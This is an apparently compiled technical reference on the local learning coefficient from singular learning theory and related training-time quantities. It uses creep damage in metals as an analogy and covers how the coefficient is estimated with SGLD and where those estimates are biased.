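# The local learning coefficient and other training-time quantities as compact summaries of a neural network's state

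## What a compact summary of a network's state would have to do

A compact summary of a neural network's state is one or a few numbers that engineers compute during or after training to describe the network's condition without inspecting every part. The leading candidate is the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, and measures how tightly the data constrain the network's parameters. Other candidates include measures of curvature and of the parameters' overall size. People hope to use such numbers to notice when a network starts computing something in a new way and, though this is much harder, to get some warning before it behaves badly.

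### Networks, loss and training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called parameters. A toy language model has a few million, and some commercial ones have hundreds of billions. The loss measures how badly the formula does on given data. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, averaged over a text. If the model gave the right word a probability of one half, the loss on that word is 0.69, and if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6.

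At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, finds the direction in which a small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. A run may take thousands or millions of steps. Engineers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. Most of the quantities discussed here are computed from checkpoints, so we can date an event only to the interval between two of them.

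A network's loss landscape is like a map in which each point is a possible setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss at that setting. Training moves the parameters downhill. Unlike a map, the landscape has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, and at a low point there are usually a great many directions in which the loss hardly changes.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and updates those lists in a stack of layers. For each position, a component called an attention head computes a weighted average of information from other positions and adds the result to that position's list. In most language models, this information comes only from earlier positions. Other components work on each position separately. A circuit is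 a group of components that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation. In one well-known circuit, a head adds information about the previous token to each position's list. A head in a later layer uses this information to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared, and raises the probability of the same continuation. Two networks can give the same answers using different circuits, so a network's computation has to be distinguished from its behaviour.

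### Damage in metal under load

Mechanical engineering has a compact summary that works, within limits. A turbine blade or steam pipe under steady load at high temperature stretches very slowly, a process called creep, and microscopic cavities and cracks open inside it until it breaks. Because nobody can track every cavity, L. M. Kachanov proposed in 1958 replacing them all with one number, and Yu. N. Rabotnov developed the idea. Belokas and Rekatsinas (2026), in *Equation-Informed Time Reparameterization for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, define this damage variable, ω, as the proportion of the cross-section's load-bearing capacity already lost. It is 0 in undamaged material and approaches 1 at rupture.

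Let σ be the stress, the force on the part divided by its cross-section. If a share ω of the section no longer carries load, the remaining 1 − ω must carry all of it, and the stress in the sound metal is σ/(1 − ω). This is the effective stress; at ω = 0.2 it is 1.25σ. In Kachanov's law, which Nowak (2025), in *Modelling of Creep Crack Growth Using Fracture Mechanics and Damage Mechanics Methods*, uses in the same form with other letters, damage grows as a power of the effective stress:

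$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = A\left(\frac{\sigma}{1-\omega}\right)^{r}$$

Here A and r are constants of the material at a given temperature. Damage raises the effective stress and a higher effective stress speeds up the damage, so growth is slow for a long time and then runs away. To get a lifetime out of the law, hold σ constant, collect the terms in ω on one side and integrate from sound metal at time zero:

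$$\frac{1-(1-\omega)^{r+1}}{r+1} = A\,\sigma^{r}\,t$$

Setting ω = 1 gives the rupture time, 1/[(r + 1)Aσ^r]. Dividing the elapsed time by the rupture time removes A and σ, and the share of life left is (1 − ω)^(r+1).

Take r = 4 and a part with ω = 0.2. The share left is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Two thirds of the life has gone by the time a fifth of the section has, and an inspector who read "20% damaged" as "80% to go" would be badly wrong. The exponent matters just as much as the reading. For 316 stainless steel at 550 °C Nowak uses an exponent of 7.622, which leaves far less time at the same damage:

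| Damage ω | Life left, r = 4 | Life left, r = 7.622 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 64% |
| 10% | 59% | 40% |
| 20% | 33% | 15% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.3% |

The turbine alloy that Belokas and Rekatsinas use as a test case is close to the r = 4 column. Their version of the law has separate exponents for stress and damage. The damage exponent is 3.792, so 34% of the life is left at ω = 0.2. At 816 °C and a stress of 455 megapascals, the alloy ruptures after about 326 hours, so about 112 hours are left at that point. None of these exponents follows from the definition of ω, so finding them requires breaking specimens. Chaboche, in *Continuum Damage Mechanics*, takes the constants from creep tests at constant stress.

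Crack length is a damage variable that an inspector can see directly. Its growth rate varies as a power of a quantity that measures how intensely the metal is creeping around the crack tip. That quantity rises as the crack lengthens, so the growth accelerates here too. Beyond a critical length, the crack spreads rapidly. Chaboche notes that the design and maintenance of hot structures rely on predictions of crack growth, an approach called "damage tolerance". Under this approach, a crack is acceptable as long as inspections will catch it before it reaches the critical length.

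Nowak simulated a cracked test piece of 316 steel that had lasted about 40,200 hours in a real test. Two quite different methods gave a critical length near 25 mm, but the predicted lifetimes varied widely. A method that ignores the damage ahead of the crack gave 84,700 hours, one that includes it gave 22,800, and simulations of the damage field gave anything from 160 to 17,000, depending on the method and on how finely he divided up the piece. Nowak reports that Kachanov's law predicts time to failure well for plain bars of a very wide range of materials. Yet the same law, with constants from plain bars of the same steel, did poorly once the geometry changed. A law fitted on small networks may likewise predict poorly when applied to large ones.

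### Order parameters and "phase transitions"

People who study training borrow more often from physics than from metallurgy. The summary they borrow from physics is the order parameter, a large-scale quantity that takes different values in different phases of a system. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the textbook account. An experimenter varies a control parameter such as temperature, and the order parameter changes at some threshold. In a first-order transition it jumps, as density does when water turns to vapour. In a second-order transition it grows continuously from zero, and fluctuations become very large near the threshold.

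An order parameter identifies the current phase, but it does not necessarily show that a change of phase is near. The density of liquid water falls by less than one percent between 90 and 99 °C, so someone who watched only the density could not tell that the water was about to boil. They could tell from the temperature if they knew the boiling point, but temperature is the control parameter. In a second-order transition, growing fluctuations could in principle serve as a warning, so it matters which kind of transition a network undergoes, if it undergoes one at all.

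That last doubt arises because people use "phase transition" in two senses. In the loose sense, it is any S-shaped curve in which a score stays flat during training, climbs steeply, and levels off. In the strict sense, there are two identifiable phases and a defined quantity, such as a free energy, that determines which is preferred, and the transition is the point at which the preferred phase changes. Hong and Hong cite an analysis in which Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel aim for the strict sense. For a two-layer network, they derive an effective potential with one minimum for memorising the training examples and another for the general rule, and the two minima exchange stability.

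Hong and Hong's own experiment fits the loose sense. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, character by character, and tracked the length and correctness of the words it produced. Several of these statistics broke sharply at about the same point in training, while the loss curve showed no unusual change. They propose word coherence as an order parameter. It may well be useful to track, but a simultaneous break in several related word statistics does not identify two phases or a quantity that selects between them.

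Smooth improvement can easily produce an S-shaped curve. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, whose criticism Hong and Hong discuss, attribute many apparent jumps in ability to all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, climbs steadily from 0.5 through 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.99, the score goes from 0.1% through 11% and 35% to 90%, though nothing abrupt has happened inside the model. A loss curve can also become S-shaped because two components each help only when the other is partly in place, even if there are no competing minima. "Abrupt change" is therefore a safer term for the curve, with "phase transition" reserved for cases where someone has identified the phases.

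### Four tests

The field has no agreed standard for what a summary of a network's state must achieve. The following four tests are this reference's own yardstick, carried over from the case of metal:

1. Repeated measurements of the same checkpoint give the same number, to within an error that is small beside the changes of interest.
2. The number changes when the network's computation changes, and stays still otherwise.
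3. The number adds information to the loss.
4. The number has a law of growth and a critical value, and together they predict failure.

Engineers' damage measurements are reasonably repeatable. In *Damage Measurements*, Lemaitre and Dufailly (1987) compared eight methods, from counting cavities under a microscope to tracking the loss of stiffness or the rise in electrical resistance. They put the relative accuracy at about ±10% on prepared specimens and judged none of the methods perfect. For a part with r = 4, a reading of 0.20 with that error means damage between 0.18 and 0.22, or between 37% and 29% of the life left, which is still good enough to plan a replacement. They also found that stiffness and electrical resistance gave similar values on the same steel. Such agreement between methods is better evidence than ten repeats of one method, because the repeats all share its bias. Likewise,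 an estimate obtained by random sampling on a network should at least be repeated with another random seed, and preferably checked with a different estimator.

The second test is harder to pass than it looks, because a measurement can change when the property it is meant to track has not. Early in a loading test, a metal's stiffness drops slightly because dislocations in the crystal move, even though no damage has occurred. Lemaitre and Dufailly deal with this by setting damage to zero below a threshold strain. The sum of a network's squared parameters has a similar problem. Many networks use units whose output is zero for negative input and proportional to the input otherwise. If every parameter that feeds such a unit is doubled and every parameter that carries its output onward is halved, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the sum generally changes. A change in the sum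 therefore does not by itself show that the computation has changed.

The training program already computes the loss at every step, so a new quantity is only worth computing if it adds information. The damage ω does this for a bar under constant load. The bar holds the load at both 5% and 50% damage, and its performance stays flat until it breaks, so all the useful information is in ω. A quantity that only rises and falls with a network's loss would take extra computation to repeat what the loss already shows. One way to check for this is to compare checkpoints that have equal loss and see whether the quantity still distinguishes them in a way that matters.

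The fourth test gives the metal case its practical value. It requires a definition of failure, a rule for how the number grows under given conditions (for a network, presumably the data and training settings instead of the load), and a value at which failure follows. The critical value is sometimes easy to set. Lemaitre and Dufailly complain that few books list it for rupture in tension and advise taking 0.5 when in doubt. Under the creep law with r = 4 the choice hardly matters, because damage reaches 0.5 only after 97% of the time it would take to reach 1. The growth rule is harder to establish, because it requires testing specimens to failure.

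A number can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. Suppose a part made of a new alloy has lost a fifth of its stiffness, and nobody has yet tested the alloy to rupture. The measurement is repeatable, reflects real cavities, and provides information that the part's performance doesn't, since the part still carries its load. The part might have a third of its life left, as with r = 4, or a seventh, as with the 316 steel, and nobody can tell which without breaking specimens. A quantity that reliably tracks the formation of a circuit in a network could have the same limitation, since a behavioural failure might come a hundred steps later or never.

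## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how much room a neural network's parameters have to move around a given setting without raising the loss. Unlike a straight line fitted to points, which has one best slope and one best intercept, a network usually has a continuum of best parameter settings, and some have far more room around them than others.

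### Regular and singular models

The straight line is a regular model, which means that different parameter settings give different predictions and every small change to the parameters changes the predictions in proportion. Formally, the second condition is that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predicted probabilities respond to each small change, is positive definite. A model that breaks either condition is singular.

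The classical large-sample formulas of statistics assume that a model has a single best parameter setting and that the loss around it is shaped like a bowl. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Consider a network with one hidden unit, which multiplies the input x by a parameter a and squares the result. The network then multiplies this by a second parameter b, so its output is b(ax)². Doubling a and dividing b by four leaves the output unchanged, and when b = 0, a has no effect at all. The same thing happens in large networks. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the matrix before it can take any values without changing the output. The classical formulas therefore fail for neural networks, and the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to replace them.

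### Volume and its exponent

Let w\* be a parameter setting at a local minimum of the population loss, meaning the loss averaged over the source of the data instead of over the training sample. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the settings near w\* whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε. The volume of that set, V(ε), shrinks with ε, and for small ε it follows the law

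$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the LLC, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. Watanabe proved the law for real-analytic losses, meaning losses that equal their Taylor series near every point. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and V is proportional to ε^λ.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the parameter settings within tolerance ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so the exponent λ is 1. With d parameters, the disc becomes a ball or an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Every regular model with d parameters therefore has λ = d/2, or one half per parameter.

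The loss (u + v)² depends only on the sum of the two parameters. The settings with loss within the tolerance ε form a strip along the line v = −u. Its length stays the same as ε shrinks and its width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2, the same value as for a regular model with one parameter.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so the parameter settings with loss below ε form a cross. On the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, these settings satisfy |w₁| < √ε/w₂². Integrating over w₂, with |w₁| capped at 1, gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the ε^(1/4) term dominates, so λ = 1/4. Levine uses the example a²b², which has a similar cross with area 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

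| Loss near the minimum | Settings within tolerance | λ | Share of V left when ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁²w₂⁴ | cross | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| (u + v)² | strip | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| w₁² + w₂² | disc | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| regular, 10 parameters | ball or ellipsoid | 5 | 1/10²⁰ |

The local learning coefficient, λ, is roughly half the number of parameters in use, with parameters that affect the loss only weakly near the minimum counting for less. An unused parameter adds nothing, and one that enters the loss only as a separate fourth-power term adds 1/4, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, miss such differences. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/2, with w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4. Every second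 derivative of both functions is zero at the origin.

We can also interpret λ as a number of bits. Picking out a region that fills half of a neighbourhood takes one bit, one that fills a quarter takes two, and so on. Halving the tolerated error multiplies V by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to specify parameters that meet the tighter tolerance. This is one extra bit for the disc, a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴, and 500 bits for a regular model with 1,000 parameters.

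The LLC also stays the same if we describe the network with new parameters, as long as a smooth map with a smooth inverse relates them to the old ones. Near w\*, such a map stretches volumes by a factor that lies between two positive constants, so V(ε) changes by at most a constant factor and the exponent stays the same. The rescaling that changes the sum of squared parameters therefore doesn't change λ, and the LLC passes the second of the four tests. Lau and colleagues stress that this property holds only in the limit of small ε. The volume at any fixed ε can change, so an estimate made at a finite tolerance may still depend on the parameterization.

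### From a change in λ to a change in computation

Half of the argument for tracking λ during training is that λ is invariant. It has the same value at any two parameter settings that express the same computation and are related by a smooth invertible map that preserves the loss. So if λ changes, training has done more than move the network between such equivalent settings.

Bringing a component into use also usually constrains parameters that were free before. In the earlier network with output b(ax)², if the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to b²a⁴. The best settings again form a cross, with λ = 1/4 at the origin. If the correct output is instead x², the loss is proportional to (ba² − 1)². The best settings then lie on a curve, and only the distance from the curve affects the loss, so λ doubles to 1/2. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*,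 Graziani (2026) works this out for a unit that raises its input to any power r ≥ 2, and finds that λ is 1/(2r) when the correct output is zero and 1/2 otherwise.

This toy network also shows that λ can differ between networks that behave identically. With the correct output still at zero, two different settings of a and b both give zero for every input. With b = 0 and a = 1, the unit computes x², but the output does not depend on it. A small change in b raises the loss in proportion to b², so λ = 1/2. With a = 0 and b = 1, the unit produces nothing. A small change in a raises the loss in proportion to a⁴, so λ = 1/4. This may help in studying internal structure, since no test of the outputs would reveal the difference. But a jump in λ is not evidence of a change in what the network does.

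### Free energy and the critical sample size

Watanabe's theory connects λ to learning through Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with some weight on every parameter setting and multiplies each weight by the probability which that setting gave to the data. The resulting distribution is the posterior. For a region of parameter space, the free energy F is the negative logarithm of the total weight in it (before rescaling the weights to add up to one), so the posterior concentrates where F is lowest. For a neighbourhood of w\* and n training examples, Watanabe's formula is

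$$F \approx n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

where Lₙ is the average loss on the training examples. The full formula also contains −(m − 1) log log n and a random term that stays bounded as n grows.

The λ log n term comes from the volume law. A setting whose loss exceeds the best by ε has its weight reduced by a factor of e^(−nε), so settings with ε much above 1/n contribute little. The remaining settings occupy a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) and whose negative logarithm gives the λ log n term. In a regular model, this is the textbook penalty of ½ log n per parameter.

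When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ, which *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. With n examples, the odds are n raised to the difference in λ, so 1,000 examples and a difference of 1 give odds of 1,000 to 1.

When the losses differ, the outcome depends on how much data there is. Let solution B have a loss 0.01 lower than solution A and a λ higher by 5. B saves 0.01n in free energy and pays 5 log n. With natural logarithms, and ignoring the smaller terms:

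| Examples n | B's saving, 0.01n | B's penalty, 5 log n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | A, by more than 10¹⁰ to 1 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | A, about 4 to 1 |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 4,400 | 44 | 41.9 | B, about 8 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | B, by more than 10²³ to 1 |

The critical sample size is about 4,170. Ten percent more data shifts the odds from 4 to 1 for A to 8 to 1 for B, although neither solution changes. This is a phase transition in the strict sense, in which free energy determines the phase. The critical size depends on the terms we dropped. If they favour B by 5, it falls to about 3,590, and if they favour A by 5, it rises to about 4,730.

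The coefficient also governs how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. If the model can represent the truth exactly, predictions averaged over the posterior have an expected loss about λ/n above the lowest possible, where n is the number of training examples. With λ = 50 and n = 10,000, the difference is 0.005. The proofs also need a technical condition on how much the loss varies between examples, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for real data.

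### The objection from gradient descent

Large networks are trained by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating. Gradient descent follows a single parameter setting downhill and never compares the volumes of two regions. The n in the free energy formula is the number of examples, not the number of steps plotted on a training curve. Gradient descent also has to find a path from A to B, whereas a posterior can shift its weight between them however far apart they are. Lau and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that λ's role in determining which solutions a network learns is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it carries over. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link to stagewise learning under gradient descent conjectural.

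If gradient descent with added random noise runs for long enough, the parameters end up distributed according to the posterior. Letting the run go on forever and then shrinking the noise to zero gives the Bayesian answer, while removing the noise first gives plain gradient descent, which can stay in a local minimum forever. The two limits therefore need not agree when training gets stuck, as *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out for a transformer component that copies tokens.

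Most replies to the objection rely on the noise already present in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which comes from choosing each step's batch at random. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the usual argument, which treats SGD with small steps and small batches as a random process whose long-run distribution is a tempered posterior. In a tempered posterior, a temperature adjusts how heavily the data count. The argument assumes that the pattern of the noise varies slowly across parameter space. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, object that an earlier theoretical version also required minima shaped like quadratic bowls, which neural networks do not have.

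They replace the bowl with a porous material. A particle diffuses more slowly through porous rock than through open water because many passages are closed, and they observe a similar slowdown in the parameters late in training. From this model they derive a local steady state for SGD, which is the posterior corrected for how accessible each region is. The derivation assumes large batches, parameters close to a point where the gradient vanishes, and noise that a single number can describe. It also treats λ as constant within the region, so it does not establish whether SGD would end up at an A or a B with different λ.

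Larsson (2026), *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives a more direct reply. Larsson studies where gradient descent goes when it starts at zero loss and has equal random noise in every direction. The loss b²a⁴ from the toy network fits his worked example. The network starts with b = 0 and some nonzero a, where λ = 1/2. Noise keeps knocking b slightly off zero, which makes the loss nonzero, and the gradient then pushes both a and b towards zero. Averaged over many knocks, the pull on a positive a has strength 2/a, which grows without limit as a shrinks. The parameters reach a = 0, where λ = 1/4, and stay on that line. So the noise moves the network from a unit whose output is unused to a unit whose output is zero, and λ falls even though the loss started at zero.

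Larsson's general result suggests the same drift towards lower λ for any real-analytic loss. He does not prove that the noisy process converges to the limit he describes, and his method does not cover noise that, like that of SGD, depends on direction and position in a general way. Requiring an analytic loss also excludes networks whose units output zero for negative input. He uses the loss on a fixed training sample, whereas Watanabe's λ is defined for the population loss. His analysis also starts at zero loss, so it does not cover how a network gets from a high loss to a low one.

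An experiment by Lau and colleagues fits the idea that SGD is biased toward degenerate solutions, more strongly under some settings than others. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs. A higher learning rate (the size of each step), smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) each went with a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished them. The true λ of this network is unknown, so only comparisons between runs are meaningful. Hoogland and colleagues add that small autoencoders go through sudden transitions under both Bayesian inference and SGD, but say the general connection between the two remains to be understood.

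The noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) may affect the stages of training less than it affects where training ends up. A deep linear network, which multiplies several matrices with no nonlinear step between them, learns in stages. The loss stays on a plateau near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions, then drops sharply to the next plateau. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find that SGD noise carries information about this progress without fundamentally changing it. In these networks the gradient itself produces the stages, so a theory of where noise carries the parameters would not explain them.

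Levine's survey, dated September 2026, counts the link between Bayesian theory and gradient descent as a central open question. Levine mentions one reason to think the two are close, which is that Khan and Rue derive SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. But the survey's problem "Opposing staircases" shows how much is missing even for deep linear networks. The LLC is defined at a local minimum, while the loss of these networks plateaus at saddles. Because some directions lead down from a saddle, the volume of settings whose loss is less than ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero as ε does, so there is no exponent to measure. The problem is to find a suitable replacement, and then to prove or refute that it rises as the loss falls. Levine suggests a candidate that counts only settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

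The smallest case has two parameters, a and b, and the loss ½(1 − ab)². At a = b = 0 the loss is ½, and raising both parameters together lowers it. Near that point, the settings with loss within ε of ½ satisfy roughly |ab| < ε. Their area is about 4ε(1 + log 1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. At the solution, ab = 1, the exponent is 1/2. The candidate therefore falls along with the loss, when it was expected to rise in steps as the loss falls. Another replacement might do better, but the expected rise clearly does not follow from the definitions alone.

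### What one exponent leaves out

Suppose a model predicts a number with mean sθ and random error of variance 1, and the true value of θ is 1. The excess loss is

$$K(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}s^2(\theta - 1)^2$$

Here s is the effect of θ on the predictions. The settings within tolerance form an interval of length 2√(2ε)/|s|, so λ = 1/2 whether s is 0.01 or 100. The size of s affects only the constant c, which the definition of λ discards. The sign of s affects neither c nor λ, because K contains only s². Two language models, each with one parameter and each fitted to its own data, would therefore have the same λ even if the parameter raised the probability of refusing a request in one model and lowered it in the other. λ differs from 1/2 only when s = 0, where θ has no effect and λ is zero.

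λ does not depend on s because it is an exponent, and the invariance described above requires this. Hoogland and colleagues also warn against reading λ as a measure of how broad or sharp a valley is, since the loss aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃² has λ = 3/2 for all positive a, b and c. With finite data, however, s affects how tightly the data constrain θ. At n = 10,000, a tolerance of 1/n admits every θ from about −0.4 to 2.4 when s = 0.01, but fixes θ to within about 0.00014 when s = 100. A sampler working at finite settings can therefore return a number that depends on s even though λ does not.

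λ also does not identify a computation. The losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ both have λ = 1, though the first constrains two parameters and the second constrains three. Graziani gives a subtler example for networks whose units raise their inputs to a power. The functions that such a network can represent form a curved shape, which may cross itself and have sharp cusps. λ falls at a cusp, where some parameter changes no longer have a first-order effect on the output. But λ can keep exactly its ordinary value at a crossing, because it depends only on the immediate neighborhood of a single parameter setting, and the branches that cross can come from settings far apart.

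A low λ does not mean that the network has learned something simple in the everyday sense, either. Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory, argued that explaining a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for low λ is circular. Lau and colleagues accept the point and give their own example, a model with one parameter w that outputs w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. λ is 1/2 at w = 1, where the model computes the identity, and 1/16 at w = 0, where it computes the lookup table, so a Bayesian learner using this model would need less data to settle on the table. They consider the example contrived, because a real network's parameters do more than blend two ready-made functions, and they hope that λ in real networks does correspond to simplicity in some more general sense.

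It is not known, even for very small networks, whether the solutions with the smallest local learning coefficient (λ) are ones that people can read from the parameters. Trained networks often add numbers modulo p (clock arithmetic) with sines and cosines, a method that is readable in this way. Levine asks whether, near such a solution, every exact solution with the smallest λ must use that method, and proposes p = 5 with nine hidden units as the first real test. A positive answer would only concern how readable the solution is. Levine notes that nothing in the theory guarantees that the solution with the smallest λ implements the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that gives the same answers on the training data and fails elsewhere.

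## How to estimate the coefficient and check the estimate

The standard estimator of λ, from Lau and colleagues, randomly samples parameter settings near the trained ones and measures how much higher their loss is, on average, than the trained parameters' loss. Computing λ directly from its definition would require finding the volume of a region in a space of millions of dimensions, which nobody can do.

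### From a checkpoint to a number

The estimator starts from the free energy formula, F ≈ nLₙ(w\*) + λ log n. Solving it for λ requires F, which involves an integral over the whole neighbourhood of w\*. Watanabe showed that the average of nLₙ over parameter settings drawn from a posterior at the right temperature agrees with F in its leading terms, so this average can replace F. The procedure has five steps.

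1. Choose a checkpoint w\*, at or near a local minimum, and compute its loss Lₙ(w\*) on n examples.
2. Define the distribution to draw from, called a localized, tempered posterior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The inverse temperature β, normally 1/log n, reduces the weight of the data. The localization strength γ acts as a Gaussian prior centred on the checkpoint w\*, which keeps the draws near it.

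3. Draw settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps. With step size η and the loss Lₘ on a batch of m examples, each step is

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left(-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma(w^*-w)\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\eta)$$

4. Discard the early part of the chain of draws, called the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Multiply the excess loss by nβ:

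$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{mean loss of the draws} - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

For n = 10⁶, the natural logarithm of n is 13.8, so nβ is about 72,400. If the checkpoint has a loss of 2.0000 and the draws average 2.0005, the estimate is 72,400 × 0.0005, or about 36.

The large multiplier also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.0001 in the mean loss changes this estimate by 7. If losses on individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 2.5 million independently chosen examples has a standard error of 0.0006, which is larger than the excess. Lau and colleagues shuffle the dataset once and go through it in consecutive batches. Each complete pass therefore covers the same examples as the baseline, and most of this error cancels.

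### Choosing the settings

In the experience of Lau and colleagues, step size matters most. Steps that are too small leave the chain close to where it started, and the estimate comes out too low, while steps that are too large make the chain numerically unstable, and the estimate comes out too high or overflows. To check the step size, they use the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a sampler that accepts each proposed step with a probability that falls as the numerical error grows. SGLD accepts every step, but one can still compute this probability for, say, one step in twenty and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is lower, the steps should be smaller. Their appendix reverses this advice, evidently by mistake, since it also explains that low acceptance means large numerical errors.

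The step size also limits how short the chain can be. In a direction where the loss has curvature μ, the chain becomes unstable once η exceeds about 4/(nβμ), and it needs about 2/(ηnβμ) steps to settle. If the steepest direction has 10,000 times the curvature of the flattest direction that matters, the chain therefore needs at least 5,000 steps. RMSProp preconditioning helps by giving each parameter its own step size, based on how large its recent gradients were. In a small network, Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers over eight orders of magnitude without changing the function. The estimate stayed constant, but only with a preconditioner set by hand to undo the rescaling. Without one, they would have needed impractically small steps.

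For the localization they recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when chains misbehave, though some of their own experiments use 100. How much γ does depends on the other settings. A parameter with no effect on the loss takes a random walk with a pull back towards w\*, and by the update rule its standard deviation after T steps is √((1 − e^(−ηγT))/γ). Applied to their published settings, this gives:

| Network | Step size η | γ | Steps | Spread reached | Spread γ would allow |
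|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 1,000 parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Deep linear, about 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 50,000 | 0.03 | 1 |
| ResNet18 image classifier | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 3,000 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Digit classifier, 1.9 million | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 400 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Two-layer transformer, 3.4 million | 10⁻³ | 100 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first three rows, the chain ends long before γ has any effect on such a parameter. Step size and chain length limit how far the parameter drifts there, and a chain twice as long would let it drift about 1.4 times as far. Readers therefore can't infer much about where the draws went from γ alone.

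A higher β makes the draws favour low loss more strongly, so the estimate reflects a smaller tolerance, but it also requires smaller steps. Watanabe proved that the estimate is unbiased as n grows if β = 1/ln n. In practice, people often choose β in other ways. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the product nβ as a setting to tune, and Lau and colleagues used β = 1/ln 100 for their transformer, which was trained on about 5 billion tokens.

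A chain is long enough when the loss along it has stopped rising, since even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate of the coefficient. Lau and colleagues discard the first 90% of each chain in their experiments on linear networks and ResNet18. Batches can be small. On a small network with two hidden layers, SGLD with batches of 32 agreed with full MALA for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples and took far less computation. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives four to eight as the typical number of chains. Using more chains reduces the random error but not any bias from the settings, which all the chains share.

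Each SGLD step takes about as much compute as a training step on a batch of the same size, so one estimate for a finished model takes little compute, but tracking the coefficient through a whole training run takes much more. In one set of ResNet18 runs, training took 30,000 steps with batches of 512, and every 1,000 steps Lau and colleagues ran a chain of 3,000 steps with batches of 2,048. The sampler processed twelve times as many examples as the training did. Their 208 ResNet18 experiments took about 287 GPU hours in total, including training.

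### Why the estimate is not λ

For a loss shaped like a bowl, we can work out exactly what the estimator returns. Take one direction u with curvature μ, so that the excess loss is ½μu². The draws then follow a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), and their average excess loss is ½μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives the formula in Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*:

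$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{x_i}{1+x_i}, \qquad x_i = \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{\gamma}$$

A direction with a large x contributes nearly ½, as it should. One with a small x contributes almost nothing, although it too adds ½ to λ. With three directions at x = 100, 1 and 0.01, the estimate is 0.495 + 0.25 + 0.005 = 0.75, and λ is 1.5. Changing only the localization gives:

| Localization | x in the three directions | Estimate | True λ |
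|---|---|---|---|
| 10γ | 10, 0.1, 0.001 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| γ | 100, 1, 0.01 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| γ/10 | 1,000, 10, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
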